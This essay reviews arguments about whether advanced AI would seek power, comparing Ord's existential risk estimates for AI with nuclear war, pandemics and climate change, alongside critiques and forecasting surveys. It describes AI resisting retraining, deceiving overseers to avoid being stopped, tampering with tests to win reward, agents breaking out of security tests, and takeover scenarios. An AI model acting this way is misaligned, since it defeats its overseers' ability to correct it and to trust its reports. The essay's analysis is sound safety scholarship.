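Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that most agents would seek power. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In a much simplified version, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and choose one of two final states. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes, and shutdown comes first in only two of them. With nine final states in the room, shutdown would come first in only a tenth of the rankings. For most possible reward functions, then, the best policy is to avoid shutdown and keep more options open.

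Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics, but he objects that "power" here just means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that seeks power in this sense might have a benign goal, such as saving the whales.

He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can do things like count sheep there, but it can never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room still has two, an agent's favorite outcome will be in Dreamland in 98% of rankings. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most AI systems would go there and stay. If one replies that an intelligent agent would regard all 98 states as much the same, then the number of states no longer matters, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

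Thorstad's most important objection is that counting possible goals reveals little about which goals training will produce. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the street, such as robbing, blackmailing or murdering her, but that doesn't make a decently raised person likely to do any of them. The theorem is still true of the set of all possible goals. It would predict what real systems do only if training chose their goals more or less at random, which training is meant to avoid.

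### When power is predictable

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a more general defense. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. Let L(A) be the set of all the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about from position A. Then A gives more power than B if

L(B) ⊂ L(A)

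The agent can do everything in A that it could do in B, and something more. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which is expected value measured by its own preferences, and that we know nothing about which outcomes it prefers. Such an agent is more likely to choose A than B, because A is never worse and is better for some goals. If A widens the agent's options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose A and will even accept a small risk to reach it.

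Tarsney uses this to support several of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can still do nothing, which has roughly the same effect as being dead, so survival adds options without removing any. Free information doesn't remove options either, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power add many kinds of options, although Tarsney admits this case involves more idealization.

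Most real choices are less simple, because each option makes some things possible and rules others out. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. With four possible outcomes, for example, an agent in position A can rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. Suppose the agent values each outcome it likes at 1 and every other outcome at 0.

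| Agent's preferences | Expected utility in A | Expected utility in B |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent prefers position A if it is easy to please and position B if it is hard to please, so nobody can predict its choice without knowing something about its goals.

This problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because it could then bring about almost any outcome it liked. Tarsney's argument is therefore most informative about AI that could realistically take over, and much less informative about AI in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power is risky. This means the premise that AI would try to take control is not independent of the premise that it could. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be very difficult has a reason to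 lower both probabilities.

Gallow also assumes random goals but is more skeptical. He finds that rational agents would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their desires and choose actions that give them more choices later, but he finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung respond that Gallow mostly analyzes one-off decisions, whereas they expect dangerous power-seeking to involve a sequence of decisions.

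Even if an AI system seeks power, it need not take power from people. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses anything. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney doesn't claim that this will be true of AI and people, and he thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be hard. But he notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

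His model may not fit real AI, which might have competing habits instead of one consistent set of goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take this possibility seriously because reinforcement learning can produce habits that appear only in certain situations. They reply that planning is so useful that advanced AI will almost certainly be able to do it, and that a system that can plan will recognize the value of power. Even an AI that acts on habit could seek power if doing so had often worked in training. AI could therefore seek power without being perfectly rational, but this behavior would be harder to predict from general principles.

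### Whether an agent would keep its goals

Resistance to being retrained is especially worrying, because retraining is how developers would correct a mistake. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose that goal overnight. She paints all day without pressing it, and stops on the second day because she no longer wants a blue wall. She never failed to pursue a goal that she still had.

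A critic in an online discussion of the paper replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows that it won't get painted unless she keeps wanting it. Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely. He claimed only that giving it up isn't irrational, and he wasn't predicting what AI would do.

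That prediction depends on how an agent evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent anticipates the effects of the change and judges them by its current goals. In the earlier example, such an agent compares 100,000 paperclips with 10,000 and keeps its goal. An agent that judges each day by whatever goal it has on that day would do better to switch to a trivially easy goal. "Harmless" here means that the agent won't abandon the goals its designers gave it. If those goals are wrong, the same stability makes the agent harder to correct.

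The instrumental argument for goal preservation therefore still holds for agents that plan ahead and judge the future by their present goals. Developers have a practical reason to build such agents, because an agent that might abandon its goal halfway would be of little use for long projects. Southan found it plausible that AI will preserve its goals for reasons other than pure instrumental rationality. Gallow is skeptical about most of Bostrom's list, and goal preservation is the only item on it that he accepts.

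### Knowing human values and caring about them

An AI could understand what people want without wanting it too. This answers a common objection, that an AI clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to know that we didn't want it to. Ord agrees that it would know. In his scenario, the system deceives people because it realizes that its goals conflict with theirs and that they would try to stop it. Researchers did not know how to build a system that would respond to such a conflict by changing its own goals instead of working around ours.

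Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent system might not come to care about morality by thinking about it. Even if there are moral truths that move any fully rational being to act, he says, a system could be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. A superintelligent system might reflect on its final goals and revise them, but nothing guarantees that people would prefer the new ones.

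Thorstad thinks language models have weakened the older examples. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, and it refused because this would cause unnecessary harm. He concludes that we cannot simply assume that superintelligent AI would interpret its instructions as crudely as the system in Russell's story.

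This answer is good evidence that a language model can understand what people mean, but weaker evidence that it cares. Developers train models to give such answers, and Thorstad observes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly tell us. The answer is still some evidence of caring, because a model that understood human values and cared about them would give it too. To tell whether a model cares or only gives the right answers, researchers have to look at what AI systems do when they could gain by acting badly.

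### Language models and the return of agents

In his 2024 talk, Ord conceded that language models had changed the argument. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned by reinforcement to beat an opponent and had no information about human values. Language models learn mainly by predicting text. Ord said they are not inherently agents, so the classic scenario he had focused on "doesn't directly apply". They had also been trained on about a trillion words of human writing, he said, including novels and works of ethics, which are full of judgments about how people behave. In his view, the challenge had shifted from giving AI enough information about ethics to making it care about ethics.

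The concession weakens both claims about goals. A system that only answers questions may have no lasting goal, and so no reason to seek power. If a system already understands words like "fair" and "harm", developers no longer have to define human values from scratch.

But Ord expected that people would be able to build powerful agents out of language models. He hoped they might not have to. Developers could first build advanced AI that was not an agent and use it to make agents safer, or governments could ban advanced agents while people still benefited from other systems.

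Developers have since built the agents. In 2025 and 2026 they again relied heavily on reinforcement learning, rewarding language models for solving math problems, writing working code and completing long tasks. They have a commercial reason to build agents because, as Tarsney notes, AI that can carry out complex plans on its own can replace human labor. These systems now do much more than answer questions. The OpenAI agents, for example, coordinated to break out of their security tests. The part of Ord's concession about agency was true of the leading systems in 2024 but no longer is.

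The part about human values still holds. Today's agents are built on language models, so they know far more about what people want than game-playing systems did. But reinforcement learning has brought back the old problem with reward functions. If a coding agent is rewarded when a program passes a set of tests, it can write a good program or tamper with the tests. If tampering works and nobody notices, training will reinforce it. This is much like an agent putting a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomatoes, except that the coding agent may know its developers would object.

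Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward honesty and obedience, and can have language models help judge whether an agent behaved well. Whether the method makes AI less aligned therefore depends on what developers reward and how much cheating they catch.

Reinforcement learning also affects how capable AI might become. Ord suggested that language models might level off near human ability because they learn from text that humans wrote. He thought new kinds of training could take them further, though perhaps more slowly. Reinforcement learning may not have this limit, because a system that learns from results can discover methods that appear in no human text.

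The classic scenario is therefore more relevant than it was in 2024, but it still doesn't describe most of today's agents. An agent that fixes a bug is finished when the bug is gone, but one that has to keep a business growing has a goal with no natural end, and more money, more computing power and fewer interruptions would nearly always help it.

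## Why AI is placed above nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

Ranking advanced AI above other dangers requires an estimate of the risk from each, not just reasons to worry about AI. For every danger he considered, Ord estimated the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Michael Aird lists all of Ord's figures in a database of existential risk estimates he compiled in 2020.

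| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
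| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| **All human-caused risks** | **1 in 6** |
| **All existential risk** | **1 in 6** |

"Other environmental damage" includes overpopulation and biodiversity loss. "Other human-caused risks" include nanotechnology, extreme scientific experiments and permanent dystopias. The last two totals are the same because natural risk is too small to affect the rounded figure.

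Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the risk from AI were only 1 in 30 and the risks from nuclear war and climate change were each 3 in 1,000, AI's would still be about eleven times as high as either. AI's lead over engineered pandemics is less secure, because the same adjustments would put pandemics at 1 in 10 and AI at 1 in 30.

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird found a factor-of-three margin of error surprisingly precise for such a subject. He also noted that a high estimate has more room to fall than to rise. The true risk from AI could be a hundred times lower than 1 in 10, which would put it level with nuclear war and climate change, but it can't be a hundred times higher.

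### How Ord reached 1 in 10

Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues a simple breakdown. He saw about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he saw an 80% chance that humanity will come through the transition still in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance that it won't:

0.5 × 0.2 = 10%

Ord based the 50% largely on other people's estimates. He said that AI experts and the public had both given similar figures in surveys, and that anyone with a very different number should have to explain it. The 20% was more of a personal judgment. It has to cover every later premise in his argument, from the power of intelligence to the permanence of the loss. His main reason for it was that the people trying to align AI were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful.

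He also rejected the idea that people should assume they will stay in control until someone proves otherwise. He suggested starting with a chance of losing control between 5% and 95%. Combined with a 50% chance of advanced AI, that gives a total risk of 2.5% to 47.5%. The lowest total risk is below his estimate for engineered pandemics, so under his approach AI ranks first only if the chance of losing control is more than about 1 in 15.

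Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that a 20% chance of disaster was hard to believe when nobody would want the disaster and people would be causing it themselves. Ord replied that countries had built nuclear weapons even though they could lead to mutual destruction, and that some strategists had seen that possibility as an advantage. He was more worried that the evidence about AI would stay ambiguous. If some developers put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, the second group will go ahead while the first holds back. The most optimistic developers could then decide how much risk everyone else faces, even if they are wrong.

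The first of Ord's two numbers now looks low. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave an 80% chance of reaching a slightly easier milestone before 2100. Multiplying that by Ord's second number, 20%, gives a total risk of 16%. But the second number could also have changed since 2020. In his 2024 review, Ord thought that a race between the world's largest technology companies had made AI more dangerous, new interest from governments had made it less so, and the shift to language models had mixed effects.

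Ord's view on pandemics was similarly mixed, but he judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. He said none of the figures had moved far. They are also too coarse to show small changes, because he usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten. The risk from nuclear war could double and still appear as 1 in 1,000.

### What humanity's survival rules out

Natural risks come lowest because humanity has already faced them for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If they had a probability p of causing extinction in each century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be

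(1 − p)^2000

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 2,000 centuries |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.01% | 82% |

If the risk were 1% per century, humanity would therefore almost certainly have died out by now. At 0.1%, survival would have required some luck, and at 0.01% it would be unsurprising.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worked this out in more detail in 2019. According to Aird's database, they found that the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 100,000 per year, or 0.1% per century. The longer history of the genus *Homo* suggests an upper limit of about 1 in a million per year, or 1 in 10,000 per century, which is the same as Ord's total for natural risks. The argument also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet, because humanity has survived those too.

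One objection is that only survivors can look back on their survival. Wiblin imagined thousands of inhabited planets, where the survivors would look at their own history and conclude that the risk was low, however high it really was. Ord replied that the length of the record is still evidence, because if the risk were high, almost everyone asking about it would be living much earlier in their species' history. Koehler pointed out that a younger species might not yet be clever enough to ask. Ord admitted that this kind of reasoning is very confusing and that some theories about it could cause problems for his argument.

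The record is also better evidence about extinction than about the collapse of civilization. Farming is only about 10,000 years old, and cities and writing about 5,000, so there has been much less time for a natural disaster to end civilization for good.

Humanity has hardly any record of surviving new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they had carried a 10% risk of extinction per century, humanity would still have had a 92% chance of surviving until now, so its survival is only weak evidence about whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%. There is no such record for AI that is more capable than people in almost every domain, because nobody has lived alongside it yet.

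Ord infers from this only that one good reason for thinking new technologies safe is missing, not that they are very dangerous. When Koehler asked whether he gave higher estimates to less familiar dangers, he agreed that there was a strong connection, because more experience of a danger usually provides more evidence that it is rare. Koehler then objected that people would end up worrying most about whatever they understood least. Ord agreed that ignorance alone was not enough reason to worry. For AI, he relied on the argument that humans dominate other species because of their mental abilities. Anyone who finds that comparison weak should think that AI's position in the table depends a good deal on the lack of evidence.

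### Nuclear war and climate change

Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within a hundred years at 5%, and the chance that such a war would destroy humanity's potential at 2%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war. By his estimates, advanced AI is ten times as likely to be developed as a full-scale nuclear war is to happen, and ten times as likely to end in existential catastrophe if it is.

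The 2% is low because there is no known way for a nuclear war to kill everyone. The main candidate is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and darkens and cools the Earth. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought it could cause extinction. Ord found that current researchers disagreed and, when asked, couldn't see how it would happen. People in New Zealand, for example, could fish and might keep an industrial society going. Luke Oman, who co-authored a 2007 paper on nuclear winter, estimated a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 that nobody would survive a severe scenario from that paper.

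Ord's 2% is at least 200 times higher than Oman's estimate, partly because it includes the risk of a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Ord had met people who thought recovery was 99.9% likely and others who thought it was only 10% likely. He found the lower figure hard to accept because civilization has arisen independently more than five times, but Wiblin pointed out that there has been only one industrial revolution.

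Ord also allowed for unknown effects. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed the idea of nuclear winter, so scientists may have missed other effects. A future arms race could also produce ten or a hundred times as many weapons.

Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%, which is half the existential risk he assigns to AI. Nuclear war would therefore rank below AI even if every such war ended humanity's potential. To rank it higher, someone would have to think that nuclear war is more likely, or AI less dangerous, than Ord does.

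In 2024 Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen, mostly because of changes in the chance of war and the number of weapons. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to fighting each other. The last major treaty limiting American and Russian weapons was due to expire in February 2026, and Ord thought stockpiles would probably grow. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn from the field. These changes matter for his ranking because he had based his low estimate partly on existing arsenals being too small for any known route to extinction.

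While writing the book, Ord expected to show fairly easily that climate change was not much of an existential risk, but he couldn't. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a paper in *Nature* had ruled out a runaway process in which carbon dioxide emissions make the oceans evaporate completely. Scientists also doubted that a less extreme process could warm the planet by about 40°C, but they were less sure. Burning all the accessible fossil fuels could cause 9–13°C of warming by 2300, which would be catastrophic, but Ord knew of no clear way for that to cause extinction.

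Most of the existential risk from climate change therefore lies in the most extreme outcomes, and these had become less likely by 2024. Emissions were no longer following the worst of the four standard scenarios and were heading for somewhere between the two lowest. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The bottom of the range rose too, so the mildest warming also became less likely, and climate change could still do very serious harm even though the existential risk is smaller.

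### Engineered pandemics

Among the specific dangers in the table, engineered pandemics rank closest to AI. Ord considers them more than 300 times as risky as natural ones. The worst pandemics in history killed perhaps a tenth of the world's population, and European civilization survived the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people. Evolution favors deadliness only when it helps a pathogen spread, but a person designing a weapon can aim for as many deaths as possible.

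Over the whole century, Ord expected more of this risk to come from small groups that want to kill everyone than from countries at war. Such groups are rare and have few resources, but biological techniques are quickly becoming easier to use. He said students could use the gene-editing method CRISPR about a year after its invention. As more people gain these abilities, the chance grows that one of them will want to cause a catastrophe.

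Ord divides a catastrophe into three stages: a danger has to arise, spread across the world, and then reach the people who are hardest to reach. A disease may fail at the last stage because some people live in remote places or are aboard submarines. A hostile AI system could look for them and change its plans when people changed theirs. A virus can mutate, but it can't work out that people have built a shelter and plan a way in. Terrorists who released a virus could make such plans, but they might die in the pandemic themselves.

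This difference affects how well defenses work. Ord was encouraged in 2024 by cleaner indoor air and by genetic sequencing that can detect unfamiliar pathogens. Such measures should work against many diseases, including new ones. A defense against AI might stop working once an intelligent opponent had studied it. Ord also welcomed how quickly Covid-19 vaccines were developed. Several were ready within a year, although experts had expected to wait at least two. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and researchers kept making pathogens more dangerous to study them.

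AI is the greater danger in this comparison only if it becomes a capable opponent. A pathogen can kill people without goals, long-term plans or control of the economy, but a hostile AI system would need several of these to take over. Ord's ranking therefore depends on the view that an intelligent opponent's advantages outweigh the extra steps needed to create one. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* also concludes that AI probably poses a greater existential risk than pandemics, supervolcanoes and solar flares, but it leaves out nuclear war and climate change. It also acknowledges that the research it draws on is speculative.

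### When nobody dies

AI also ranks first partly because of how existential catastrophe is defined. A permanent loss of human control can count even if nobody dies, whereas nuclear war and pandemics can hardly cause an existential catastrophe without killing vast numbers of people. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was "not claiming that AI is an extinction risk". He suggested that an AI system might keep humans alive because it found them interesting, but that their future would then depend on its goals instead of their own.

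Counting only extinction could move AI below engineered pandemics in Ord's ranking, but probably not below nuclear war. Ord doesn't say what share of his 10% for AI is extinction. If the share were less than a third, AI's extinction risk would be below the 1 in 30 he gives engineered pandemics, although that figure also includes some risk of permanent collapse. The share would have to be below 1% for AI to fall behind nuclear war. In a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophic risk, which asked specifically about extinction, the median answers were 5% for superintelligent AI, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war.

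The comparison changes more for someone who mainly wants to prevent deaths this century. On Ord's figures, a full-scale nuclear war is half as likely as an existential catastrophe from AI, but it would certainly kill a huge number of people, while an AI takeover might not. His table puts the existential risk from AI a hundred times higher than that from nuclear war partly because he thinks humanity would probably recover from the war, but recovery wouldn't prevent the deaths the war caused.

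### Which danger gets the blame

The risks in Ord's table can overlap because one catastrophe can have several causes. If terrorists use a language model to design a pathogen, Ord counts the risk under engineered pandemics, but he could equally count it under AI. Suppose half of the risk from engineered pandemics depends on help from AI. Counting that half under AI instead would raise the AI figure from 10% to 11.7% and cut the pandemic figure to 1.7%, without changing the total risk.

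AI could also contribute to nuclear war. Aird mentions systems that have no goals of their own but upset the balance between nuclear powers as a side effect of doing their job. For instance, a system that was very good at finding hidden missile submarines might make a country fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack, and so tempt it to fire first. War could also increase the risk from AI, since a country might rush to use systems it had not made safe.

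Causes can also be compared by how much the total risk would fall if each one were removed. Ord guessed that removing the threat of war between great powers would cut total existential risk by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points, partly because such a war could make other dangers worse, including AI. His guess for climate change was 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Such figures can add up to more than the total, since a catastrophe that requires two causes is counted under both. They are more useful for deciding what to work on, but they don't produce a simple ranking.

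The AI row is itself hard to interpret. Ord doesn't define exactly what it covers, and Aird lists five possibilities:

- AI that doesn't try to do what its operators want;
- AI that tries to, but makes a catastrophic mistake;
- AI that serves its operators against the rest of humanity;
- AI that follows the values people think they have, which turn out to be the wrong ones;
- AI without goals of its own that makes the world less stable.

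Ord concentrates on the first, and Aird could not tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate includes any of the others. If Ord left them out because he thought they were negligible, it is odd that his table includes a danger with odds of one in a billion.

In Ord's calculation, the 20% is the chance that humanity doesn't stay in charge after creating something more intelligent than itself. A gradual loss of control seems to fit that description. A dictator who used obedient AI to rule the world forever fits less well, because a human would still be in charge. That outcome might belong with the permanent dystopias under "other human-caused risks".

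Adding misuse or a gradual handover to the 1 in 10 would increase AI's lead. But if the figure already includes them, a deliberate takeover by unaligned AI may not be the highest risk. Aird tentatively thought that the first four possibilities could all be substantial, with none more important than the other three combined. If they split the 10% equally, each would be 2.5%, slightly below engineered pandemics.

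### Fodor's much lower estimates

James Fodor challenged Ord's two largest specific estimates in 2020. Aird's database lists Fodor's figures as 0.05% for unaligned AI and 0.0002% for human extinction from an engineered pandemic. Ord's estimates are about 200 times higher for AI and more than 10,000 times higher for pandemics. Fodor said that nobody should take his exact numbers very seriously, because there was too little information to make sensible estimates. He gave them to show where and how much he disagreed with Ord. He also complained that Ord doesn't explain how the figures in his book follow from its arguments, which makes the figures hard to criticize.

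Fodor divided the risk from AI into four steps. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with his own figures, combining the two middle steps:

| Step | Fodor | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms people at nearly everything arrives within a century | 50% | 80% |
| It has the power to dominate humanity | 10% | 10% for both |
| It has a reason to do so | 10% | |
| It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 10% | 99% |
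| **Total** | **0.05%** | **about 8%** |

Fodor argued that intelligence is not enough to gain power. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan were not the greatest minds of their time. They took over existing organizations by winning loyalty or inspiring fear, which he thought would be difficult for a machine without a body. Shah answered that AI could deal with people through a screen, as people were doing with each other during the pandemic. He agreed that a single AI system was unlikely to become powerful enough to take over, putting the chance at 5%. He was more worried about many systems acting together.

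Fodor objected that Ord assumes AI will try to get as much reward as possible, whereas people often settle for something good enough or act out of habit, and AI might too. This is a reasonable objection to treating power-seeking as inevitable, but it doesn't show that the chance is only 10%, especially since developers want AI that can pursue long projects.

The two differ most over whether AI's control would last. Fodor argued that a superintelligent agent could change its goals over time, just as people are not bound by what evolution "programmed" into them. Shah thought that AI misaligned enough to subjugate humanity had less than a 1% chance of later changing in a way that set people free. Shah's argument is stronger, because an agent that plans ahead has reason to protect its goals, and if they did change, the new ones might be no better for people. But 99% confidence that AI's control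 would last is probably too high, because AI could lose control even if its goals stayed the same, for example if rival systems fought each other.

If Fodor's AI estimate replaced Ord's in the table, AI would rank below nuclear war and climate change. Raising only the last step of Fodor's estimate from 10% to 50% would bring his total to 0.25% and put AI back above both.

Fodor's first step has also become harder to defend. He considered the real world much harder for AI than video games, partly because it often has no clear measure of success. Shah bet that AI would work well on tasks without such a measure within five years, and ChatGPT did so in about half that time.

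For engineered pandemics, Fodor multiplied five probabilities:

- a pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible: 1%;
- someone could create it within a century: 10%;
- someone makes and releases it: 20%;
- public health measures fail in every major country: 10%;
- tests, treatments and vaccines come too late: 10%.

He pointed out that even Ebola, which kills up to about 90% of those infected, is far less deadly than extinction would require. To leave only 7,000 people alive, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity. There can also be a trade-off between how easily a pathogen spreads and how deadly it is. In one experiment, researchers altered a deadly bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, but none of the animals infected this way died. An attacker would need to test a new pathogen on many people without being caught, and far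 more scientists would be working to prevent disease than to cause it.

These are good reasons to think extinction would be difficult, but 0.0002% is probably too low. Natural diseases are a poor guide to what a designer could achieve, because evolution did not select them for killing everyone. The last two steps are also closely related. A pathogen that could defeat quarantines in every major country might well spread too fast for vaccines, so the chance that medicine fails after public health has failed should be higher than 10%. Ord's estimate also includes permanent collapse, which might require fewer deaths.

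Even so, other evidence suggests that Ord's pandemic figure may be too high. In 2017 Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the existential risk from biological warfare and terrorism at 0.00019% per year, or about 0.02% per century, roughly 175 times lower than his estimate. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* argues that Ord doesn't adequately support his estimates for natural or engineered pandemics, but it also finds little credible support for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lower estimates. If engineered pandemics are less dangerous than Ord believes, AI's lead over them is larger. Fodor's figures put the risk from AI at 250 times that from engineered pandemics, compared with three times in Ord's.

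Outsiders can't fully check the pandemic figure, because Ord withheld details that might help an attacker. When Wiblin asked how much he had held back, Ord answered, "Quite a lot." He added that readers shouldn't simply trust people who say they have heard frightening things.

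## What researchers and forecasters estimate

Ord and Fodor each gave their own individual estimates. Since 2022, several organizations have put similar questions to forecasters, AI researchers and people who work on AI safety. The median estimates of the chance of extinction or something close to it range from 0.38% to 25%. In most of these studies, the people answering did not compare AI with other dangers, so the results are evidence only about the size of the risk. A forecasting tournament in 2022 and an expert panel in 2026 also provide evidence about how AI ranks against other dangers.

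### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields related to existential risk. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts over four stages and wrote down their reasons. They competed for prizes. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 could not be checked in time to award these, so the institute instead rewarded people who accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts.

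The participants considered two outcomes: a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction, which the institute defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. These were the superforecasters' median estimates:

| Outcome and cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
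| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

The superforecasters' ranking depends on the outcome and the date. They thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests that they expected roughly 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with about 2% of nuclear ones. In their forecasts for 2030, nuclear weapons rank first for both outcomes, and AI ranks first for extinction only in those for 2050 and 2100.

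Hadshar writes that the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI roughly an order of magnitude above that from nuclear weapons, and that Ord agrees about the ratio. The figures don't support this. The superforecasters put the risk from AI at three times the risk from nuclear weapons by 2050 and five times by 2100, while the ratio in Ord's table is a hundred. The superforecasters also disagreed with Ord about which risk ranks second. In a separate survey after the tournament, they put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear weapons, whereas Ord considers engineered pandemics much more dangerous than nuclear war.

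The experts gave much higher estimates. The median AI expert saw a 12% chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the experts' median for extinction from nuclear weapons as 0.55%. The experts' extinction estimates were therefore seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters' for both dangers, but both groups rated extinction from AI a little over five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons.

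The experts probably also ranked AI first as a cause of global catastrophe, the lower threshold. Their median for a catastrophe from any cause was 20%. If AI accounts for 12 points of that, all other causes together account for 8. This is approximate, because the two medians come from different sets of experts and one catastrophe can have several causes. The superforecasters gave 9% for any cause, and AI's share of that was less than a quarter.

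The superforecasters' ranking is easier to interpret than the experts' because the same people judged both dangers. The experts' 3% for AI comes from AI specialists, and if their 0.55% for nuclear weapons comes from nuclear specialists, the difference partly reflects who goes into each field. The institute also found that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear weapons. Someone who is pessimistic in general gives higher estimates for every risk, which distorts the size of each risk much more than the order.

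Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement. In the survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labor, or had transformed the world to a comparable degree. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%, up from 0.225% and 2% without the assumption. The higher figures cover extinction from any cause, and the lower ones only extinction from AI. Under the shared assumption, the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, so some of the remaining gap seems to be about how quickly a disaster would follow.

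The written arguments were mostly about whether AI could kill everyone. Skeptics cited the logistical difficulty and the millions of people in remote places whom an AI system would have little reason to hunt down. More worried participants replied that AI might improve itself until it found a way, and that it might need to succeed only once. Few people changed their minds, despite the prizes for persuading others.

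Participants who best predicted others' forecasts were less worried than the rest. In the top fifth by this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among only five AI experts. No one knows whether this skill carries over to predicting events in 2100. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters beat the experts mainly at predicting one another's forecasts, perhaps because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

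The institute also asked how participants would allocate money and researchers' time. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. The only exception to AI's lead came after the tournament, when superforecasters divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending on these risks. They gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total, but saw AI as underfunded, so an extra dollar would do more there.

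### The expert panel of 2026

The institute later asked its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the same lower threshold, in a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The panelists gave separate answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

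According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's estimates for a catastrophe caused by AI were:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
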